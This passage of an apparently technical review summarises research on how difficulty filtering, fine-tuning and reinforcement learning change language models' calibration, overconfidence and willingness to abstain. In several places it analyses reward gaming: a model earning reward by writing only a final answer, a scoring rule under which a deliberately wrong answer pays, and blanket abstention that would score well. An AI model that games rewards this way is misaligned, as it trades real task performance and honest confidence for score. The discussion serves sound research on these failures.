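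Labels of this kind can also make a model abstain too often. In another variant, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answers to failed questions with phrases such as "It is not known". LLaMA-13B then answered 44% of the same ParaRel test questions, with 87.1% accuracy, so it got 38% of the whole set right, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the model got only 41.5% right, so many of the questions labeled as unknown were probably of a kind that it could soon have learned to answer. Offline difficulty filters have the same problem, because their pass rates become outdated as the model learns.

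Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether it matters which fine-tuning questions are labelled "I don't know". They measured how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was by counting the wrong answers in 12 samples from the pretrained Llama 2 7B. They then fine-tuned the model in three ways: with reference answers throughout, with "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned at random.

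Only the model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions learned to abstain more as test questions became less familiar. The model trained on reference answers gave more wrong answers as familiarity fell, and the model trained on random labels behaved much the same at every level of familiarity. The training data therefore has to pair abstentions with questions the model cannot answer, not just include them.

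Kang and colleagues explain this as a "blind guess". When a model cannot learn the link between an unfamiliar question and its answer, it can reduce its training loss by predicting the mix of labels across such questions. To test this, they arranged the MMLU training data so that the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% B and 50% C, whichever letter was right.

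The same happened in reinforcement learning. With a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options gets an average reward of −1.75. Models guessed when the reward for abstaining was −3 and abstained when it was 0.

Reward models showed the same pattern. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model gave unfamiliar answers high scores whether they were right or wrong, and when all were wrong, it gave them low scores. The familiar examples were half correct in both cases. The share of correct answers among hard training examples can therefore affect how an evaluator judges answers to hard prompts more than the share across the whole training set.

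Relabelling works better for some mistakes than for others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models to refuse, but the models refused only 33% of the test questions where their errors drew on real knowledge about the subject. The internal states behind these errors were too varied for the models to learn a consistent pattern of refusal.

### Removing what the model does not know

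None of these relabelling experiments deletes the unfamiliar examples, as a filter would. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer by deleting individual claims. They fine-tuned the Qwen3-4B base model on different edits of the responses to 3,468 prompts. The trained models wrote about 500 varied topics and 500 people, and an automated fact-checker measured the share of their claims supported by evidence.

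| Training responses | Supported, varied topics | Supported, biographies | Refusals, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 76.6% | 36.0% | 4 |
| Same, without claims the model finds improbable | 81.2% | 45.1% | 3 |
| Same, without claims the model cannot recall | 84.2% | 56.2% | 252 |
| Written by the model | 73.0% | 34.0% | 6 |
| Same, without unsupported claims | 79.2% | 37.8% | 14 |

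The method in the last row resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning because it keeps the parts of the model's own output that pass a check. Deleting the unsupported claims made the trained model more reliable but less informative. Its biographies contained 2,453 supported claims, compared with 5,066 for the model trained on unchecked output.

Another likely cause of the many refusals in the third row is that the training data could include examples of abstention as well as lacking unknown facts. Becker and colleagues asked the model five questions about each claim to find out what it could recall. A second model then rewrote the response without the claims that failed this test, and could write a refusal if too little was left. Deleting improbable claims improved reliability without producing more refusals, which suggests that a model learns abstention from examples of it, and not merely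 from the absence of hard material.

The best argument for filtering fine-tuning data is that examples beyond a model's knowledge teach it to guess, so leaving them out reduces false claims. This argument is weaker for rejection sampling, where the model usually wrote the accepted answers itself. It applies more to datasets like those of Tong and colleagues, who trained other models on answers from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL. Some of the hard solutions they restored may have been beyond the weaker models they trained. Becker and colleagues measured factual support and refusals, so their results do not show whether confidence became better calibrated.

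### Overconfidence from imitation itself

Fine-tuning can damage calibration even when prompts aren't filtered by difficulty. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on two instruction datasets cut to the same size: Alpaca, which contains responses generated by a GPT model, and OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by volunteers. They measured the ECE of token probabilities on ordinary text, factual statements and MMLU.

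Fine-tuning generally raised ECE, more with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant, and ECE usually rose further with each pass over the data. Accuracy was mostly stable, so most of the change must have come from confidence. LoRA limited the increase in ECE, and later training on human-style preferences added little to it. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant improved calibration, but further passes reversed the gain.

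Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm because its responses are more alike. They support this with a plot of the responses' meanings rather than an experiment that varies only diversity. If they are right, rejection sampling carries a similar risk on easy prompts, where it collects near-identical solutions. An experiment on filtering would also have to fix the number of examples and passes, because a filter that leaves a small dataset could do harm if the trainer makes more passes over it.

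Two later papers find overconfidence after training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested three ways of eliciting models' confidence and found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, regardless of chat format. Instruction-tuned models have usually had other training besides imitation, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of imitation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studied three methods by which models improve on their own outputs and found that overconfidence grew with each round. Recalibrating the model afterwards greatly reduced its ECE.

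### Learning from wrong answers without imitating them

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses a method called CalibSFT, in which the model learns to write reasoning only from correct answers but learns confidence values from all answers. The researchers sampled 50 answers per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the question's pass rate and the answer's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the pass rate for 17 × 24 were 0.25, the answer 408 would get a target of 0.625 and the answer 398 a target of 0.125.

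On mathematics benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.14 and AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80, while accuracy fell by less than a point. Accuracy fell much more in Cacioli's experiment, although the models and tasks also differ. On other kinds of questions, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less overconfident on these questions, but its confidence was no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

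The method also provides indirect evidence on two-sided filters. In the raw data, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, meaning the model never or always solved those questions. The researchers then took equal numbers of examples for each of 100 target values, which cut the share of these extreme targets to 2%. They report that calibration stayed comparable. Removing most of the never-solved and always-solved questions therefore did little harm to calibration when wrong answers with low targets remained. Cacioli's filter, by contrast, had removed one end of the difficulty range and left most of the other.

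The lack of hard prompts explains the lower accuracy that Tong and colleagues found, and it probably explains why Cacioli's filtered model never learned to report low confidence. Restoring those prompts would not be enough to teach answer-level confidence, because if every answer in the training set is correct, the answer-level target is always 1, however hard the questions are. Question-level targets can still vary, since a correct answer to a question with a pass rate of 0.3 can have a target of 0.3.

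Imitation explains overconfident token probabilities better than filtering does, since Zhu and colleagues found them without any filter on pass rates. But imitation does not explain the difference between Cacioli's two runs. In the unfiltered run, the model was trained to imitate more text, over more updates, yet the share of answers with near-maximum confidence fell by half.

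## Experiments on confidence in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on correctness can leave a model overconfident in its answers. To find out whether a difficulty filter contributes to this, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the filter and measure its confidence each time. The closest experiments either vary the difficulty of the prompts but measure accuracy, or measure confidence but vary the algorithm or the reward.

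### Training on easier or harder prompts

Bae and colleagues compared eleven online filters with an unfiltered run. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,100 correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, then trained it with GRPO for 256 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Filter | Average accuracy |
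|---|---|
| None | 26.3% |
| Drops all-wrong groups | 24.9% |
| Drops all-correct groups | 24.2% |
| Drops both | 27.3% |
| Keeps pass rates of 0.1–0.9 | 28.4% |
| Keeps 0.2–0.8 | 29.8% |
| Keeps 0.3–0.7 | 30.1% |
| Keeps 0.4–0.6 | 29.9% |
| Four stricter one-sided filters | 23.8% to 25.9% |

The unfiltered run scored below every two-sided filter and above every one-sided filter. However, the first four rows, which differ only in how they treat unanimous groups, suggest that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. Dropping only one kind of unanimous group lowered accuracy by 1.4 or 2.1 points, but dropping both kinds raised it by 1.0. Some of the benchmarks are also small. AIME, a school mathematics competition, has only 30 problems but makes up a fifth of the average, so a single problem moves the average by 0.67 points.

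The 3.8-point gain from the 0.3–0.7 band is harder to dismiss, because accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 rose from 57.2% to 64.6%. However, the paper's results by difficulty level imply an overall accuracy of only 61.6% on that benchmark with the same filter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 39.6% with no filtering, 39.9% with unanimous groups removed, and 41.8% with the 0.3–0.7 band.

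These runs do not cleanly test the argument that dropping unanimous groups leaves the direction of the update unchanged. The reward gave up to one point each for a correct answer, the required format, and text free of other languages. The filter used only correctness, so it also discarded groups that had a gradient because their answers differed in format or language.

Bae and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their training curves show two effects that a calibration study would have to control for. With the 0.2–0.8 filter, about half the answers in each batch were correct throughout training, because the selected problems became harder as the model improved. An evaluator trained on those batches would therefore have a constant base rate near 50%. The filtered models also learned faster. With the 0.4–0.6 band, the model passed the unfiltered run's best validation score in fewer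 than half the steps. A study should therefore compare the models' confidence at equal accuracy as well as after equal numbers of steps.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model only on prompts that dynamic sampling would discard. The researchers sampled 512 answers to each MATH problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and collected 190 problems that the model solved either every time or never. When they ran GRPO on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update.

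This confirms that such prompts carry no correctness signal, but it can't show whether the KL penalty on always-solved prompts helps preserve the model's confidence. GRPO normally starts from the reference model, and this run had no other prompts to move the model away from it.

The same paper grouped the MATH training problems by the results of eight attempts at each. Training on problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others gave an average accuracy of 38.1%, compared with 37.6% for the full set. Training on problems that the model failed on all eight attempts gave an accuracy 5.75 points lower than training on the full set, and with a 7-billion-parameter model the gap was 11.2 points.

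One reason may be that the rare successes on hard problems include lucky guesses. On a geometry problem that required several steps, the model earned the reward by writing only the final answer. The researchers trained a copy of the model on this problem alone. After 58 training steps, its average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46 and its accuracy on MATH500 had fallen from 65.0% to 48.4%. Training on a single problem is an extreme case, but GRPO gives its largest positive advantages to rare successes in any run. A filter with a lower bound removes many of these guesses, so it might make a model less prone to guessing while also removing chances to learn doubt.

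A coarser division by difficulty had smaller effects. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the difficulty levels that come with MATH. Training with GRPO on all levels gave an average accuracy of 39.1%, compared with 38.9% for Level 3 alone and 38.0% for Level 5 alone. The paper does not report calibration for these runs.

### Easy problems and the length of answers

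Dropping easy problems could also raise confidence by making answers longer. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shorter but not Worse* that easy problems usually need little reasoning, so a model trained without them learns that long answers earn rewards. They also argue from information theory that, on average, each further token of reasoning can only reduce uncertainty about the model's final answer, even if the token contributes nothing to the solution. A filter that lengthens the reasoning could therefore raise the final answer's token probability without making the answer correct more often.

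To keep answers short, Bounhar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on a set with many moderately easy problems. They dropped the problems the model solved in all 16 attempts but kept those it never solved. When they raised the token limit from 16,000 to 42,000 for 256 of the unsolved problems, the model solved some of them. After the first stage of training, the average answer on six benchmarks had shrunk from 11,491 tokens to 6,270.

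The limit on response length, rather than the easy problems, may have shortened the answers. Training capped responses at about 16,000 tokens, and at the start more than 15% of them reached that limit. Truncated responses received no reward, so the limit alone encouraged shorter answers. A control run with the same limit and no easy problems would have separated the two causes, but the paper doesn't include one.

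The shorter answers were also less accurate at first, with accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems falling from 73.3% to 60.0% after the first stage. It recovered to 70.0% after a second stage on harder problems. Bounhar and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it remains a hypothesis that training on easy problems lowers confidence by shortening answers.

### Confidence at different levels of difficulty

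Zhou and colleagues studied confidence in a GRPO run on all of MATH. They sorted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers into five bins by the share of wrong answers in the group, from under 20% to at least 80%. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. By step 240, confidence had concentrated near its maximum for both correct and incorrect answers.

Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty in this analysis but did not vary it. Every bin comes from the same model, which had trained on all the problems, so the result cannot show whether easy or hard prompts caused the increase. Training on easy problems could make a model more confident on hard ones too.

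They blame the limit that GRPO's clipping puts on each update. If the limit is 20%, a token in a correct answer gets no further upward push once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a token in a wrong answer gets no further downward push once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value. Both directions have a limit, although Zhou and colleagues call this asymmetric, and the downward limit is looser in terms of log-probability.

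The clipping explanation also fits poorly with a test in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. On an artificial forecasting task, GRPO was equally overconfident with a clipping limit of 20%, a limit of 0.1% and no clipping, with an ECE of 0.239 each time. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation had an ECE of at most 0.005 in all three cases. The task was much simpler than mathematical reasoning, but if clipping harms calibration, the harm had a good chance of appearing there.

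### How division by the standard deviation distorts forecasts

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* trained models to forecast outcomes that are partly random. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the forecast had given to the actual outcome. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. When the event happens, the forecast of 0.8 earns 0.13 more than the other. When it doesn't, 0.8 earns 0.41 less. The average difference is

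0.7 × 0.134 − 0.3 × 0.405 = −0.028

so training without the division moves the model towards 0.7, the right forecast.

In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the sizes of these wins and losses, so the better forecast always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. Since 0.8 wins 70% of the time, its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training pushes the model past the right forecast towards certainty. In larger groups, the sizes still affect the advantages, but the division shrinks the occasional large loss more than the frequent small gain.

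The paper compared GRPO with two other algorithms. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a value function as its baseline. The artificial task had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". In the realistic task, Qwen3-4B forecast whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell, and the outcomes came from laboratory data.

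| Algorithm | ECE, artificial task | ECE, gene task | AUROC, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial task, GRPO ended up giving the highest available probability to every category above 0.5 and the lowest to every category below it. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls. The two versions of GRPO differ only in the division, so comparing them gives strong evidence about its effect.

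The result applies when the reward depends on a stated probability. Ordinary training on mathematics rewards only correctness, so there is no forecast to distort. The distortion returns if the trainer adds a reward for confidence, especially in unanimous groups, where the answers are all correct or all incorrect. The confidence reports in such a group all have the same outcome, as in the forecasting task, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences between them. In a mixed group, the larger gap between rewards for correct and incorrect answers usually accounts for most of the standard deviation. A filter that drops unanimous groups would therefore remove the worst of the distortion, but also the clearest training signal about confidence.

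### Overconfidence under a plain correctness reward

Models can also become worse at ranking their own answers when the trainer leaves out the division. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-Math models using GRPO without the division or a KL penalty. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when a model gives its own tokens high probability. For each question, they calculated how often the model was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, and averaged the results over questions. Accuracy rose during training while this average fell.

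Unlike AUROC over a whole test set, the score compares only answers to the same question, so it isolates answer-level confidence. Wang and colleagues do not report ECE, so their results concern only ranking.

Their explanation considers each pair of correct and incorrect answers in a group. They show that, to a first approximation, GRPO's update increases the average confidence gap over these pairs. A ranking score depends only on whether each gap is positive, so the average can rise while the ranking gets worse. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 1 and 0.1, both in the right order. If training changes the gaps to 3 and −0.5, the average rises from 0.55 to 1.25, but the score falls from 1 to 0.5 because the second pair is now in the wrong order.

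Their alternative, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), gives each pair the loss log(1 + e^(−gap/τ)), where τ is a constant they set to 0.5 for the larger model. In the example, the total loss rises from 0.73 to 1.32, so CAPO would discourage the change. Its updates concentrate on pairs that are in the wrong order or close to it. On the 2025 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model had a ranking score of 0.79 after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO. Its accuracy was at least as good with CAPO.

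The mathematics shows only that GRPO doesn't guarantee a better ranking, not that it must make the ranking worse. To explain the decline they observed, Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy problems and so raises the probability of correct and incorrect answers together. If so, filtering out easy problems should slow the decline. They did not test this, although one of their comparisons comes close.

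The comparison involves CoDaPO, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose. It multiplies each question's update by the model's average confidence c and a factor for difficulty, where d is the share of wrong answers in the group:

weight = c · (1 − 4(d − 0.5)²)

The second factor is 1 when half the answers are correct, 0.36 when the success rate is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when all or none are correct. CoDaPO also samples the questions with the highest weights a second time, so it works as a soft band filter. Wang and colleagues found only limited gains in ranking over GRPO. This suggests that concentrating on medium difficulty causes little of the overconfidence and does not fix it. The evidence is indirect because CoDaPO also favours questions on which the model is already confident, which could offset any benefit from the difficulty factor.

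CAPO also filters answers. It ignores correct answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, because they are probably lucky guesses, and incorrect answers to which it assigns very high probability, because they are probably near misses. The filter kept training stable, but adding it to GRPO did not improve the ranking.

### Whether overconfidence grows depends on the measure

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both token probabilities and stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems. Their "positive calibration error" (PCE) counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

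| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes overconfidence worse. The PCE of token probabilities supports this, rising from 0.312 to 0.362, but the other calibration errors fell. Accuracy rose by 11 points, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that was already too confident. By the paper's definition, PCE can't be larger than ECE, but the reported values often are, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. In that case, the rise in PCE would mean that the answers in overconfident bins became more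 overconfident, even if there were fewer of them.

AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence, consistent with the decline Wang and colleagues found. The evidence is therefore stronger for a loss of ranking ability than for a general rise in calibration error. If a study of difficulty filters reported only ECE, readers could mistake higher accuracy for more informative confidence.

Ma and colleagues also try to prove that overconfidence is unavoidable. They argue that a correctness reward is highest only when the model puts all its probability on one correct answer. But a model that computes 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 half the time and as 240 + 168 the other half also earns the full reward. Since the objective doesn't require the model to collapse onto a single answer, the cause of the collapse must lie in how training proceeds.

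Their second argument is that repairing calibration can reduce accuracy. Suppose that a model is overconfident and that its more confident answers are also more often correct. It can lower its average confidence by shifting probability towards the less confident answers, but this makes it less accurate, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. The argument applies to confidence measured from the answer itself, such as token probability. A model that states its confidence separately can lower the stated number without changing its answer.

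### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues rely on this separation. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the Brier penalty to the correctness reward.

They prove that other scoring rules would also encourage both correct answers and honest confidence, provided that the penalty has a suitable bound. The logarithmic score's penalty is unbounded. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being correct, giving that answer and reporting 50% confidence earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would earn more by being wrong. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

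For the main experiment, the researchers trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

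| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the correctness reward alone, the model's ECE almost exactly equals its share of wrong answers on HotpotQA and the other datasets. Together with an AUROC of 0.50, this implies that its stated confidence was close to 100% on nearly every question. ECE still improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the extra confidence made calibration worse. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, which is true of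 the datasets the model was not trained on but not of HotpotQA.

RLCR reduced the error in both settings. The separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first model's answers, came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but ranked answers less well elsewhere. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, uses the same internal representations for solving and judging, and has to keep adjusting its confidence as it improves. They did not test these explanations separately.

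The mathematics experiment used 15,000 Big-Math problems that had passed the filter for solve rates between 0 and 70%. ECE, averaged over three mathematics test sets, was 0.39 before training, 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with RLCR. A variant that first learned from 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped considerably.

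The error of 0.10 on the mathematics tests is larger than the 0.03 on HotpotQA, where the training set included many questions the model could not answer. This difference should not be attributed to the filter, because the subjects differ and the mathematics tests include GSM8K, whose school problems are probably easier than most of the training set. The filter was also offline, so the model trained on fresh answers with their true success rates. The model may have lacked practice on problems it could solve more than 70% of the time, but the solve rates used for filtering came from a different model.

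Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and report an average ECE of 0.139, compared with 0.372 for stated confidence after GRPO. Average accuracy was 56.5% with RLCR and 60.4% with GRPO. However, the GRPO model scored only 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so most of the average loss may come from asking the model for its confidence. A larger gap remained on the 2024 AIME problems, where RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO scored 40.0%.

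### Question-level and answer-level targets

Ma and colleagues' own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and the confidence report separately. The advantage of the reasoning tokens depends only on whether the answer is correct. The reward for the confidence tokens increases as the stated confidence gets closer to a target that combines the group's success rate with the correctness of the individual answer. DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

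The group's success rate is a target for the question as a whole, so it suits the confidence that *CALIBER* elicits before reasoning, while correctness is a target for an individual answer. Ma and colleagues also trained models with each target alone.

| Target | Average ECE | ECE on MATH500 | ECE on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.128 | 0.049 | 0.130 |
| Group success rate | 0.209 | 0.038 | 0.433 |
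| Correctness of the answer | 0.138 | 0.068 | 0.141 |

With the group target alone, the model was well calibrated on MATH500, where it got about 90% right, and badly overconfident on AIME 2025, where it got 30% right. This may be because it learned how often it succeeds on the training problems and predicted similar success rates on harder ones. If so, a difficulty filter that changed the success rates in training would also change this error. Answer-level targets seem to reduce the error somewhat, because a model that can recognise a faulty solution relies less on the question to predict whether its answer is right.

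The answer-level target has its own weakness, because the reward uses the absolute rather than squared distance to the target. If the model can tell only that an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a report of 0.7 is off by 0.42 on average, while a report of 1 is off by 0.3. The reward therefore favours extreme reports. The group's success rate counteracts this by supplying targets between 0 and 1. A filter that drops unanimous groups would remove the group targets at exactly 0 and 1, so it would change what the model learns from DCPO even though the correctness update stayed the same.

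### A narrow range of prompts or too few confidence values

If training on filtered batches compresses a model's confidence towards the middle, the model should be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. The RLCR model that Ma and colleagues trained shows part of this pattern. Its ECE on the 2024 AIME problems was 0.224, mostly from overconfidence. On the easier MATH500, its ECE was 0.051, with no clear sign of underconfidence.

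The same pattern can arise without a filter if a model uses only a few confidence values. Suppose it reports a confidence of 0.6 or 0.7 on almost every question, averaging 0.65. It would be underconfident by 25 points on a test where it gets 90% right and overconfident by 35 points on one where it gets 30% right. Ma and colleagues found that their RLCR model's reports clustered near the extremes. This is evidence against compression toward the middle in that run, and it shows that clustered reports need not produce underconfidence on easy questions, where a confidence near 1 is roughly right.

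The size of the error helps distinguish the explanations. With eight answers per group, dynamic sampling shifts a prompt's apparent success rate by at most 12.5 points. That shift alone cannot explain overconfidence of 20 points or more on hard questions, though a narrower difficulty band or poor extrapolation to unfamiliar prompts could add to the overconfidence.

An experiment with four RLCR runs could separate the two causes. Two runs would use dynamic sampling and two would keep every group. In each pair, one model would first learn to use the whole range of confidence values, for instance from CalibSFT's balanced training set. All four runs would start from the same model and prompt pool and omit the division by the standard deviation. The researchers would compare the models at equal accuracy, on test questions sorted by pass rates from many fresh samples.

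If filtering compresses confidence, both filtered models should report too little confidence on easy questions and too much on hard ones, and the error should shrink when the group size rises from 8 to 64. If the cause is a shortage of confidence values, the preliminary training should reduce the error with or without the filter. A fifth run could drop unanimous groups from the correctness update but keep them for the confidence update, as DCPO's separate advantages allow. If that run were as well calibrated as the unfiltered ones, trainers could keep most of the filter's benefit for problem solving without losing the examples that teach a model when to be confident.

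## Experiments on refusing unanswerable questions

A model can also express doubt by abstaining. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes models abstain less often on unanswerable questions, but adding such questions to the training data can raise abstention above its original level. The experiments that showed this changed both the reward and the prompts, so they are weak evidence about the effect of difficulty filters.

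### Replacing solvable problems with unanswerable ones

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured abstention before and after reinforcement learning in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their training set had 40,007 competition-style mathematics problems. In separate runs, they replaced 0, 1, 10, 30 or 50% of these with unanswerable variants. The model o3-mini wrote the variants, for example by deleting a necessary number or making it vague. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They trained with PPO for 200 steps and sampled one answer per prompt, so there were no groups of answers to filter.

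After ordinary training, all four models abstained less often on all three sets of unanswerable test questions. On UMWP, a set of word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, it instead rose to 85%. The table compares the two trained versions of each model, with the ordinarily trained version first.

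| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Accuracy on MATH500 changed only for the Llama model, which lost three points. Abstention probably did not cause the larger losses on AMC 2023, a school competition. That test has only 40 problems, and the model that lost the most had hardly learned to abstain.

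Replacing 1% of the problems had almost no effect. Three models learned to abstain when 10% were replaced, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 30%, which raised its average abstention rate to about 90% with little loss of accuracy. Replacing 50% reduced most models' accuracy on answerable problems. Average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed above 50%.

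Abstention also appeared to transfer to factual questions. On SelfAware, a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate rose from 1% to 94% when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored even higher. The training labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the variants o3-mini wrote and rejected about 13%, apparently mostly because they still had an answer or were trivially broken.

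### Why restoring unsolved prompts would not teach abstention

Shi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem and for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. The ordinary run had no unanswerable problems, so "I don't know" always earned 0. Replacing some of the problems with unanswerable ones changed the prompts and introduced a reward for abstaining, and the study has no run that separates these two changes.

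The experiments lack a run that keeps the unanswerable problems but gives every reply to them a reward of 0. In GRPO, every reply to such a problem would then have an advantage of zero, whether it was a guess or an abstention. In PPO, the advantages would be nearly zero once the value function had learned to predict a reward of 0. The model should therefore lose its tendency to abstain, much as it did in the ordinary run.

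Answerable prompts that the model rarely or never solves don't teach it to abstain either. Suppose the model gives eight replies to a hard problem: two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". If the reward only scores correctness, GRPO gives the "I don't know" the same negative advantage as a wrong answer. If none of the eight replies is correct, they all get an advantage of zero. Restoring the prompts that a filter dropped, without changing the reward, would therefore give the model more chances to find solutions but would not reward it for abstaining.

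Weights such as Linear-R, which Heckel and colleagues proposed, may be an exception because they penalise every reply in an all-wrong group. If the model rarely abstains, the penalty falls mostly on its guesses, so abstention could become more likely, though nobody has tested this.

The same reasoning suggests that ordinary training reduces abstention through prompts the model sometimes answers correctly, since only a correct answer puts "I don't know" below the group's average. A band filter fills its batches with these prompts, so it may reduce abstention faster per step. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning had reinforced one of a model's own false statements, the model chose "None of the above" less often in a multiple-choice test on it. Later checkpoints retained the false statements, and a KL penalty did not prevent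 this.

A pass-rate filter can do harm even when training rewards abstention, because it tends to drop unanswerable prompts on which the model rarely abstains. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight responses contain both an abstention and a guess, so dynamic sampling keeps them. At 8%, the rate after ordinary training, it keeps 49% of groups, and at 1% it keeps 8%. An offline filter would permanently discard most of these prompts if it ran after the model had stopped abstaining. Exempting unanswerable prompts from the filter, or teaching the model some abstention first, is therefore safer.

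The share of unanswerable problems also changes what pays. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, given what the model can tell from the prompt, and q the chance of solving it if it is answerable. Under the reward of Shi and colleagues, abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)q, so abstaining pays when

u / (1 − u) > q

If a model cannot tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, u is the share of unanswerable problems. When that share is 10%, the model should abstain only on problems it would solve less than 11% of the time. At 30% the limit is 43%, and at 50% the model should always abstain. Real models kept most of their accuracy because they can often tell the difference, but the formula accounts for why they abstain more and give fewer correct answers as the share grows.

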